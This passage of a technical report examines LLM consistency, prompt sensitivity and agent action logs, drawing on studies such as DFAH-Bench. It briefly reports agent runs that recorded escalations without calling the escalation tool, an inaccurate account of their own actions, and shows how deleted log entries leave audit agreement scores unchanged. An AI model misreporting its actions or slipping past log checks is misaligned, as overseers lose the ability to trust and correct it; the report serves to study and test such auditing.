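Khatchadourian built 108 test cases from explicit rules, and two gates judged each case three times. The generative gate was a general language model that wrote out its decision, while the typed-choice gate was a specialized model that returned one of three labels (allow, block or ask for review) with a probability for each. In one set of three cases, a bank's referral offer ended on September 15, 2025, and the cases differed only in the result of a date check. The correct decision was to allow the referral if the date was September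 13, block it if the date was September 17, and ask for review if the date was unavailable.

| Result | Generative gate | Typed-choice gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of requests giving the case's most common decision | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Decisions that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Cases with a wrong decision repeated all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Approved although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
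| Blocked although permitted | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |
| Approved although forbidden | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |

The typed-choice gate was more consistent but matched the rules much less often. Some of its errors had no immediate effect, because "block" and "review" both stop the action. If a decision counts as right whenever it correctly stops or allows the action, the typed-choice gate was right in 245 of 321 decisions (76%) and the generative gate in 308 of 316 (97%). The gap is smaller by this measure, but the typed-choice gate is still clearly worse.

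The typed-choice gate may have been consistent partly because it rarely used one of its options. It answered "review" in only 2 of the 108 decisions where evidence was missing, which left fewer ways for its answers to vary.

Nobody independently checked Khatchadourian's labels, and three identical decisions are weak evidence that a fourth would match. The providers may also have returned stored answers to repeated requests, which would inflate the agreement scores. These problems don't easily explain the difference in rule matching, but two gates are too few to show that consistent systems are generally less accurate.

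In a separate *DFAH-Bench* test, the small model Granite 4.1 3B compared two account records at a temperature of zero. The rule required it to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. The records differed by 2,000 cents, but in all three runs the model chose "investigate" instead of escalating.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models applied medical concepts with how vulnerable they were to a set of known medical mistakes. After adjustment for benchmark scores, the more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would occur. The association across models is only moderately strong statistically, but it is a reason not to choose between models on consistency alone.

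### Valid format, wrong content

Businesses often want output that is both repeatable and in a fixed format, because other software has to read it. A server can enforce a format by giving zero probability to every token that would break it. The permitted tokens keep their relative probabilities, so if "refuse" and "refund" are both valid labels and the model gives "refuse" the higher probability, "refuse" will still be more probable. Using one-word labels can prevent a correct answer's probability from being split across several wordings, but it does not make the correct label more probable.

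In the main banking experiment in *DFAH-Bench*, 99.5% of the typed-choice gate's answers had a valid format, compared with 98.2% for the generative gate. Yet the typed-choice gate matched the rules less often in the constructed cases. Its three invalid answers each contained a permitted label, but the software rejected them because the label probabilities added up to 0.99 instead of 1, which had no bearing on whether the decisions were right.

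Other automatic checks can test some of the content. A program could have caught all of Claude's invented genes by looking up each name in the table. It could also confirm that a clause cited by the refund assistant exists in the shop's policy. The 30-day clause in the kettle case would pass that check because it is real, so detecting the error requires checking whether a different clause applies.

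### What a single fixed answer hides

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that making output deterministic removes useful information. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, but greedy decoding returns the same refusal whether the model gives it a probability of 40% or 99%. Ten sampled replies would usually reveal the difference, and a business could send the uncertain cases to a person. Similarly, a safety test with a single greedy run would not reveal a harmful reply that sampling produces once in a hundred runs.

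Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four language tasks, using original and altered versions of the questions. They compared one greedy answer with a majority vote among ten samples. For almost every model and task, voting preserved more of the original accuracy when the wording changed. Claude, for example, kept 85% to 91% of its accuracy with voting and 79% to 82% with greedy decoding.

This comparison gives one method ten answers and the other only one, so it supports collecting several answers but not making them unrepeatable. A business can sample ten replies with ten recorded seeds on a batch-invariant server, see how much they vary, and reproduce all ten later. The objection therefore applies to relying on a single output, which is what many buyers take determinism to mean, but not to repeatability itself. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable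 for debugging and for regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work.

Bahuguna's results suggest that recording the probability of a single greedy answer, though it may take less computation, is a poor way to measure uncertainty when a model reasons before answering. Even when a sampled answer disagreed with the most common answer to the same question, the model typically gave the letter it chose at least 700 million times the probability of the next option. By the time the model reaches the answer, its written reasoning has almost determined the choice. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the model follows, and a single run shows only one.

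Comparing several samples is therefore a better test of uncertainty than examining one, but it can detect an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer.

### Errors that recur in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 more samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested whether existing methods could detect such errors when four open models answered science and trivia questions.

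One of these methods, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. If a share p_k of the samples falls in group k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

and it is zero when every sample means the same thing. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For errors that varied between samples, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about as good as guessing and sometimes worse. It can do worse than guessing because some correct answers vary a little and therefore look more suspicious than a unanimous mistake.

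This failure follows partly from the definition, because self-consistent errors show no disagreement for the method to detect. How much it matters depends on how common such errors are. Tan and colleagues found that, on the science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors. The share of errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal therefore grew with model size.

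Newer models also make many consistent errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed results from 53 members of a graduate course, who sampled each question 50 times. On the GPQA science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, and still wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its samples agreed. In a smaller test of 48 questions, the same level of agreement lowered the error rate from 42% to 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 37% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was less consistent. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys, which would inflate the error rates.

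Agreement was more useful in a test on easier material. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. It compared each answer with the answers to three altered versions of the question, such as paraphrases, translations or versions with the options reordered. The error rate was 9% overall, 34% for inconsistent answers and about 6% for highly consistent ones. But most answers were highly consistent, so that group still contained 60% of all errors. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

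A business that accepted only consistent answers in this test would have reduced its error rate by about a third. It would still have accepted most of the model's mistakes, and asking the questions again would have revealed few of them.

Results on law-school admission questions are more favorable to repeated sampling. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 of 1,037 questions. A vote among five samples corrected 18 of those errors and introduced no new ones, leaving about ten. GPT-5 therefore did not make most of its first-answer errors every time. These results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that the errors of leading models are deterministic and that voting cannot correct them.

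Newer models reason before answering, which may explain why their remaining errors repeat. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3, each with its reasoning mode on and off and its weights unchanged. Across five benchmarks and both sizes, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on, typically by about 13 percentage points. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. A buyer who moves to a reasoning model can therefore expect fewer errors, but should not count on disagreement between samples to expose those that remain.

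A second model can catch some of these errors if it does not share them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Using another model's internal signals to check the answers improved detection in every setting they tested. Errors overlapped more between the newer models in the finance test, where Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, about 3.5 times the number expected if the two models failed independently. They recommend checking a small sample of answers against known correct ones before relying on agreement in a new field, to measure how many errors remain among the consistent answers.

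## How rewording a request changes a repeatable answer

A deterministic model is guaranteed to give the same answer only when the input is identical. Two messages with the same meaning but different wording are different inputs, and the model computes different scores for them. This is how the kettle customer could get a refusal for one wording and a refund for another.

### Why a small change of wording can reverse an answer

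Suppose the reply to the kettle message can begin only with "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, or "Yes", which leads to a refund. The margin between them is the difference between their raw scores:

m(x) = z_Sorry(x) − z_Yes(x)

Under greedy decoding, the model refuses a refund when the margin m(x) for message x is above zero and grants it when the margin is below zero. If rewording x as x′ changes the margin by δ, then m(x′) = m(x) + δ. A refusal becomes a refund when δ is negative and larger in size than m(x).

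With a margin of 0.3, "Sorry" has a probability of about 57%. A rewording that lowers the margin by 0.4 reduces that probability to about 48%. Few people would notice the difference if the software were sampling, but with greedy decoding the refusal rate falls from 100% to zero.

A greedy answer therefore stays the same over a range of wordings and then switches. A message with a margin of 5 would keep its answer under most rewordings, while an extra comma might change the answer to one with a margin of 0.01. Repeating a message doesn't show how large its margin is. Rounding errors can also reverse a near-tie, but rewording can move the scores much further, and batch-invariant kernels don't prevent that.

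Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derived a limit on how far a rewording can move the probability of a token. A model converts a message into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which each layer of the model transforms in turn. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two wordings at some layer, and y a possible next token. When the two states are close together,

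|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

approximately. The first factor on the right measures how steeply the token's log-probability responds to changes in the hidden state. The second is the distance between the two wordings inside the model.

Liu and Chu apply this limit to one token at a time. The margin is the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities, so the same reasoning gives

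|δ| ≤ ‖∇ m(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, the rewording cannot change which token scores highest, as far as the approximation holds. If it is larger, the top token may change.

Liu and Chu tested 11 open models of up to 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using 12 prompt templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Most layers of an image classifier did roughly the opposite, moving pictures of the same kind of object closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart. The comparison is not quite fair, because they rescaled the image classifier's states to a length of 1, which keeps any two within a distance of 2, and evidently did not rescale the language models' states. Some of the growth may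 only mean that the later states are longer. Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which forcing the hidden states of two wordings to coincide at a chosen layer consistently reduced prompt sensitivity.

Changes that a person would hardly notice can have the largest effect. In one of the models, typing errors moved the hidden state further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and synonyms moved it the least of the three. A typing error can split a word into different tokens, whereas a synonym leaves most of the message's tokens unchanged.

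### From variation between runs to variation between customers

Turning off sampling removes the variation between runs, but it can increase the variation between customers. Suppose many customers have the same faulty kettle. Half of them choose wordings that give a refund a probability of 60%, and the other half choose wordings that give it 40%. If p is the probability of a refund for a given wording, the total variance in outcomes has two parts:

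total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across wordings

The first part is variation between runs of the same message. The second is variation between customers who word the same case differently.

| Method | Between runs | Between wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

About half the customers get a refund under either method. The wording modestly changes a customer's chances under sampling, but it decides the outcome under greedy decoding, where half the customers would get a refund every time they asked and the other half never would. The total can also differ between the methods. If every wording gave a refund a probability above 50%, greedy decoding would give every customer a refund, regardless of wording.

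Customers could discover by comparing replies that rewording a request can change the answer. Someone who was refused might succeed by rephrasing the request, which favors people who know how these systems behave.

Wording also varies with who is writing and how. People who write in a second language, or quickly on a phone, may make more typing errors and so receive different answers more often than other customers. Liu and Chu's results on small models suggest that this could happen, but do not show that it does. A shop could check by comparing outcomes for similar cases in its own messages.

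Determinism does make this kind of unequal treatment easier to prove. On a repeatable system, one run of each wording is enough to show that the wording changed the answer, because nothing else differed. If the system sampled its answers instead, and gave a particular answer 60% of the time for one wording and 40% for the other, a tester would need roughly a hundred runs of each to be reasonably confident of the difference.

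### How much of the measured sensitivity is real

Sclar and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 with FormatSpread, a test that changes only meaningless features of a prompt, such as separators, capitalization and spacing. According to Sadrieh's 2026 review, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, they found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. The review also cites Cao and colleagues, who later found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. That model varied slightly more across prompts than a version a tenth of its size.

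*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributed much of this apparent sensitivity to wording to crude scoring. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options instead of reading the answer it would write. On other tests, software looks for the answer in a fixed format, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if a prompt template leads the model to phrase it differently.

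Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with greedy decoding. They wrote 12 templates for each task, varying the instructions, the option labels and how they asked for a response. Where they could, they scored the results both with the usual automatic rules and with another language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference.

With the automatic rules, Gemma-2's measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the ranking of four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the automatic rules already recognized equivalent mathematical expressions, the two methods gave similar results.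 These results are good evidence that scoring caused most of the swings in average accuracy on ARC-Challenge. The judge helped less on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the same correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

A model's average score can stay stable across templates while its answers to individual questions switch between correct and incorrect. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were either all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions, ranging from 88% on short factual questions to 52% on GPQA Diamond. On the rest, about one question in four, the model was correct under some templates and incorrect under others, even with sampling turned off. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact.

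Changing the prompt template hardly moved Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, yet 7 of the 50 questions that people graded changed between right and wrong. The average stays about the same when a new template fixes about as many answers as it breaks. A researcher ranking models may care only about the average, but a customer who asks one question cares whether that answer is right.

Sadrieh measured how much of this movement averages conceal. For each question, the local span is the gap between a model's scores with the best and worst wordings for that question, averaged over all questions. The global span is the gap between the wordings with the best and worst average scores. The interaction fraction is

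ρ = 1 − (global span / local span)

If wording A succeeds only on the first of two questions and wording B only on the second, both average 50%. The global span is then 0, the local span is 1 and ρ is 100%. Across 11 test datasets and four models, ρ averaged 54%, so comparing average scores missed more than half of the sensitivity on individual questions. A business therefore cannot solve the problem by finding the best template, because the best wording depends on the case.

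### Rewording the question itself

A company can keep its prompt template fixed, but it does not control how customers word their messages. Hua and colleagues varied the templates, so their results mainly show what might happen when a company edits its own prompt.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions and five paraphrases of each, written by GPT-4o mini. They took each model's most probable answer every time. On average, rewording changed a model's answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models were also less accurate on the paraphrases than on the originals, perhaps because some had seen the originals in training.

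Some of these answers may have changed correctly, because the rewording changed the question. Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked their paraphrases by hand. In a smaller study, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered two models' accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points at a temperature of zero, but also that some paraphrases had added or dropped information. The same doubt applies to Riasat's two gene-ranking prompts, which asked for different things.

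The least accurate models were often the most consistent. Six of the 34 scored about 24% on average, with almost identical results on every benchmark, as they would if they always chose the same option number. A model that did this would give the same answer however the question was worded. Consistency and accuracy had a correlation of −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 among larger ones, so consistency was a sign of accuracy only in models that were already fairly capable.

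Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency score also rewards steady failure, measured robustness to rewording separately. They gave 15 models 26 airline customer-service tasks and 165 general research tasks, setting the temperature to zero where they could. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The robustness score is

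R = accuracy on the rewritten instructions / accuracy on the originals

with a maximum of 1. Most models coped well when the researchers made tool calls fail at random or changed the format of the data. They differed much more in how well they coped with rewording, and the newest models were generally only modestly better.

This score also compares averages. An agent would score a perfect 1 if it solved only the first 50 of 100 tasks with the original instructions and only the last 50 with the rewritten ones, even though every outcome had changed. A tester has to compare the results task by task to detect that.

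Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of its tasks is easier to manage than one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task, because the owner can find the tasks that fail and send them to a person. This is one of the best arguments for determinism, but it requires the owner to recognize those tasks in advance. A shop can route refunds after 30 days to its staff, but nobody would think to create a category for refund requests that contain the words "has stopped working", and the next customer may use another phrase.

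### Repetition and variation in the newest models

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on both repeated prompts and variants of them. Their benchmark has 544 simple prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill. The models answered every prompt six times with their providers' default settings, so they generally did not use greedy decoding.

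The researchers used pass^k, the probability that k runs are all correct. If c of the six runs on a prompt are correct, then

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from n. Family pass^4 multiplies the results for the four prompts in a family, giving the probability that all 16 runs are correct. The measure is strict. If a model gets five of six runs right on one prompt, pass^4 for that prompt is 5/15, or 33%. Even if it makes no mistakes on the other three prompts, its score for the family is also 33%.

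| Model | One run correct | Four runs of one prompt correct (pass^4) | Four runs of all four prompts correct (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

These models' average score falls by 1.3 percentage points when they must answer a prompt correctly in four runs instead of one, and by another 9.7 points when they must do so for all four prompts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the drops are 0.3 and 5.1 points.

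This split makes repetition look less important than it is, because a small loss on each prompt compounds across the four prompts. If a model's failures on the four prompts were independent, an accuracy of 96.9% would give it an 88% chance of getting all four right in one run each. If each prompt were run four times, the chance of getting every prompt right in all four runs would be about 83%. By this rough calculation, perfect repeatability at the same accuracy would recover about 5 percentage points and leave about 12 lost. Kelly and colleagues, who divide the loss differently, found that about half of it, averaged over all 18 models, came from prompts that a model failed in every run, and half from prompts that it failed in only some runs.

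The variants go beyond rewording. They may rename things, reorder clauses or change details in a picture, and the correct answer may change too. The 9.7 points therefore measure how often a model that can do one version of a simple task fails at another, which is broader than prompt sensitivity. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts, which is hard to explain if the model simply lacks the skill. But different models often failed the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that this version was harder.

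The scores are also lower than a business should expect on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of their test models had failed at least once. More than half of the prompts include images, and visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, which are closer to the work of a refund assistant that reads typed messages, the nine best models had family pass^4 scores of 83% to 97%.

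More reasoning made the models more consistent across variants, though a few gained almost nothing. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%, with most of the gain on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

### Training a model to ignore wording

Training a model on several wordings of each example can reduce its prompt sensitivity. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on four open models, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 with different tasks. All the tests used greedy decoding.

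During training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. Training on several wordings of a request at once normally averages their gradients. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Sadrieh found that for 57% of the weights, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite directions. Averaging the gradients canceled about a fifth of their size.

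Sadrieh's method PROMPT-TIES reduces this conflict in three steps. It drops the smallest weight changes from each wording, finds whether the increases or the decreases to each weight have the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. A second method, PROMPT-DARE, drops changes at random instead of by size.

On the two smaller models, these methods roughly halved the variation between wordings of the same question. Accuracy was lower than with the best alternatives on one of these models, but the highest of any method on the other. On the two models with 8 billion parameters, the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh had trained those models through small add-on sets of weights to save computation, and suspects that this kept the methods from working. The experiments don't show whether the methods would help at the size of a commercial model.

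Training on many wordings mixed at random, without correcting for conflicts, gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but did not make them notably more consistent. Training that improves accuracy therefore does not always make a model less sensitive to wording.

The main measure of variation counts only questions that a model gets right with at least one wording, so a method could improve its score by turning an answer that was sometimes right into one that was always wrong. Sadrieh found that this happened after PROMPT-TIES to one of six questions whose answers had varied a great deal under ordinary training. The model now answered four of the six the same way for every wording. This effect cannot explain the result for the model whose accuracy was also the highest, but it is a reason to check accuracy whenever a supplier advertises consistency.

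The scoring method may also affect how much rewording matters. Sadrieh mainly graded answers by how much of their text matched the reference. When the models only had to rank a list of possible answers, the gap between the best and worst wordings shrank for all four. Sadrieh prefers text matching because deployed models have to write an answer, usually without a list to choose from.

### Changes that should change the answer

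A model can also miss a change that matters. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong runs, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that had changed. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though the researchers had changed its key condition. A refund assistant would make the same mistake if it treated every message about a broken kettle as a valid claim, including one about a kettle bought thirteen months ago.

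Some training methods try to prevent this by teaching a model which differences matter. One of those in Sadrieh's comparison, CoIN, compares hidden states in groups. Let s₊ be the similarity between two wordings of the same case, and let each s₋ be the similarity between the first wording and a case with a different answer. The training minimizes

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)) ]

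where τ is a small constant and the sum covers two contrasting cases. One of the two uses the same template as the first wording, so the model cannot tell the cases apart by their instructions alone. A model that gave every message the same hidden state would be completely insensitive to wording, but s₊ and s₋ would be equal and L would stay at log 3, or about 1.1. To reduce it, the model has to bring equivalent messages together while keeping different cases apart. In Sadrieh's tests, though, CoIN never clearly beat simpler ways of arranging the training data.

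If a shop tests only whether rewording leaves the answer unchanged, an assistant that approves everything will pass. The test also needs messages with small changes that should reverse the answer, as in Khatchadourian's banking cases, which differed only in a date. The shop's policy determines the right answers for variations of the message "My kettle is six weeks old and has stopped working".

| Change to the message | Correct answer | Compared with the original |
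|---|---|---|
| "has stopped working" becomes "is faulty" | Refund | Same |
| "six weeks" becomes "42 days" | Refund | Same |
| "kettle" becomes "kettel" | Refund | Same |
| "six weeks" becomes "thirteen months" | Refuse | Different |
| "has stopped working" becomes "is the wrong color" | Refuse | Different |

An assistant that always refunds gets only the first three right, and one that always refuses gets only the last two right. The shop can rerun the whole set whenever it edits the template or its supplier changes the model.

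## What an agent's action log shows when its decisions repeat

The tests so far have mostly compared answers. A refund assistant that works as an agent may also look up the order, read the returns policy and call a payment tool before it answers. Two runs can end in the same refusal after different steps, so an auditor who wants to know how the shop reached that refusal needs a record of the steps.

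### What a log can hold

An action log lists an agent's tool calls in order. A full entry contains the tool's name, the arguments (the inputs the agent passed to it), and the result or error that came back. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, also includes the tool's schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts, and the later steps that used the result.

Many logs contain less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, recommends logging each tool's name and requires logging the type of error if a call fails. Arguments and results are optional. Instructions, user messages and model outputs are also left out by default, because they are often large and sensitive. A shop that kept the default settings could see that its agent had called the payment tool, but not how much it had paid.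 Some GitHub agent logs in *GH-AWTrace* (2026) contain tool calls and responses, but only the location and size of the file with the agent's instructions.

The detail in a log limits what anyone can compare later. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes five levels of comparison, shown here with examples from the refund assistant.

| Level | What has to match | A difference it can reveal |
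|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final label | One run refuses and another refunds |
| Set of tools | Which tools appear | Only one run reads the policy |
| Sequence of tools | Names, order and repetitions | One run pays before it looks up the order |
| Names and arguments | The calls and their inputs | One run looks up another customer's order |
| Names, arguments and results | The calls, inputs and returned values | The same lookup returns a different delivery date |

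Two runs that call the same sequence of tools also use the same set of tools, but runs that use the same set can call them in different sequences. The decision is a separate level of comparison, because two runs can match in their tools without matching in their decisions, and vice versa.

### Measuring agreement

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian runs an agent N times on one case and counts the most common result. If d_r is the decision in run r and t_r is its tool path, then

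decision agreement = max over d of (number of runs with d_r = d) / N

tool-path agreement = max over t of (number of runs with t_r = t) / N

The path can be the sequence of tool names alone, or it can include arguments and results. In one of the study's cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to decide how to handle an error in financial data.

| Run | Tools, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past fixes, reference data, escalation to a person | Escalate |
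| 2 | Reference data, past fixes | Escalate |
| 3 | Past fixes, reference data | Escalate |

All three runs reached the same decision, but each took a different tool path, so decision agreement is 3/3 and tool-path agreement is 1/3, the lowest possible value for three runs. Runs 2 and 3 differ only in the order of two lookups. Run 1 differs more seriously, because only Run 1 called the tool that passes the case to a person. If staff learn about cases only through that tool, nobody received the escalations recorded in Runs 2 and 3.

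### What two studies found

*Replayable Financial Agents* uses a stricter measure, the share of cases on which every run agreed. Khatchadourian applied it to 2,957 recorded runs of 12 configurations. Each configuration paired a model with one of two invented tasks, either assessing alerts about suspicious transactions or handling errors in financial data. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence |
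|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |

On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. In 44% of the data-error cases, at least one run used a tool that another run did not. On the alerts, it used the same set of tools in every run of every case, and only their order or how often it used each one varied.

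An agent can also take the same path and reach different decisions. In three of the alert cases, GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order every time, but its decisions varied.

These models are now old, and their logs did not reliably contain arguments or results. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian therefore collected fuller records in July 2026 from two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model ran three times on each of 100 cases from the same two kinds of task, and 570 of the 600 runs belonged to cases with three usable records.

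Average decision agreement was 95.1% for Terra and 94.2% for Sonnet 5. Agreement on the sequence of tool names was 69.4% and 66.9%. Agreement fell to 51.5% and 45.0% when arguments and results were included, not far above the minimum of 33% for three runs. Even where all three decisions matched, the full path varied in about two-thirds of cases for each model.

Some of this gap is unsurprising, because an agent chooses among only three decisions but can write its arguments in many ways, and a single reworded phrase makes two paths differ. The requests also used the providers' default sampling settings, so random sampling could explain much of the variation.

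One of Sonnet 5's cases shows why tool arguments can still matter. In all three runs, it called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate. In the first run, its search for past fixes found nothing. In the other two, it used a slightly different search term and found an entry that described 50 earlier cases and recommended escalation. A log of tool names would show three identical runs, although the agent had found a precedent for its decision in only two of them.

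Sometimes the path repeats along with the decision. In a separate *DFAH-Bench* test, two locally run models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, compared internal and external account records. The workflow required the same four tool calls in every case. Each model ran eight times on each of 50 cases, and 792 of the 800 runs were usable. Within every usable case, the decision, the final text and the full path repeated exactly. The test differed from the July one in its models, task and workflow, so it does not show which of these produced the repetition.

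As with rewording, averages can hide changes in individual cases. In older *DFAH-Bench* records, Qwen 2.5 7B's decision agreement and tool-path agreement were both 99.625%, so the average gap between them was zero. In one case, all eight runs recorded the decision to fix an error automatically, but only seven called the tool that applies the fix. In another, all eight runs followed the same tool path, but one recorded a different decision. These two exceptions canceled out in the average.

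### When a different path is harmless

A different path is harmless if the agent still gets the information it needs, makes the same changes in the outside world, and completes any required checks before acting. The refund assistant can read the policy before or after it looks up the order, since neither lookup affects the other, but it should do both before it pays. Rereading the policy wastes a little time, but a second call to the payment tool may pay the customer twice.

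Software can account for some of this. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, groups calls that do not depend on one another. In its notation, [[a, b], [c]] means that a and b are in one group and c depends on them. If a comparison ignored order within a group, runs 2 and 3 of the Gemini case would count as the same path and agreement would rise from 1/3 to 2/3, but run 1 would still differ.

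Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more consistent from run to run in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. But in the older *DFAH-Bench* records, order alone accounted for only 17 of the 122 cases where every decision matched but the sequence of tools varied. In another 58, the agent called the same tools a different number of times, and in the other 47 it called different tools. In 36 of those 47, the difference involved a control or an action. The records do not show which calls the cases required, so they cannot show how many differences were harmful.

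Differences in arguments are harder to judge. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The 1,140 runs used a temperature of 1. For two runs, the similarity of their tool sequences is

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence)

where the edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Unlike tool-path agreement, this measure gives partial credit. Runs 1 and 3 of the Gemini case differ by one added call out of three, so they score 0.67.

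Tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87, while a comparable score for arguments averaged 0.69. When a model's sequences on a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% otherwise. Argument similarity did not predict correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

That conclusion is too broad. A run counted as correct only if it called every required tool, so leaving one out could lower both sequence similarity and the share of correct runs. The scoring therefore creates part of the link between the two measures. The missing precedent in the Sonnet 5 case also shows that a changed argument can change the evidence behind a decision.

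Comparing the results that calls return helps separate harmless rewording from changes that matter. When Khatchadourian compared only the sequence of results in the July runs, agreement rose from 45.0% to 56.9% for Sonnet 5 and from 51.5% to 54.3% for Terra. So some differently worded calls had returned the same information, but most of the disagreement remained.

### When the log is incomplete or wrong

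These comparisons all assume that the log matches what happened. Khatchadourian tested the effect of an inaccurate log, using 48 runs in which two local models checked simple accounts. Each model ran three times on each of eight cases, and every decision and full path repeated exactly. Khatchadourian then copied the records, deleting the first tool call from every record in one set of copies and all the calls in another.

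Agreement stayed perfect in both sets because removing the same call from three identical records leaves them identical. Deletion can even raise the score: removing every call from the three Gemini records above would increase their tool-path agreement from 1/3 to 1.

A check of the records' format also found nothing wrong, because a list with missing calls, or no calls, is still a valid list. Checking for required tools caught the deletions in 24 of the 48 runs but missed the other 24 because those cases did not require any tools. The only check that caught every deletion compared each record with a separate list, which the software running the calls updated as each call finished. This check raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. But the record and the list came from the same process, so an action missing from both would have gone unnoticed.

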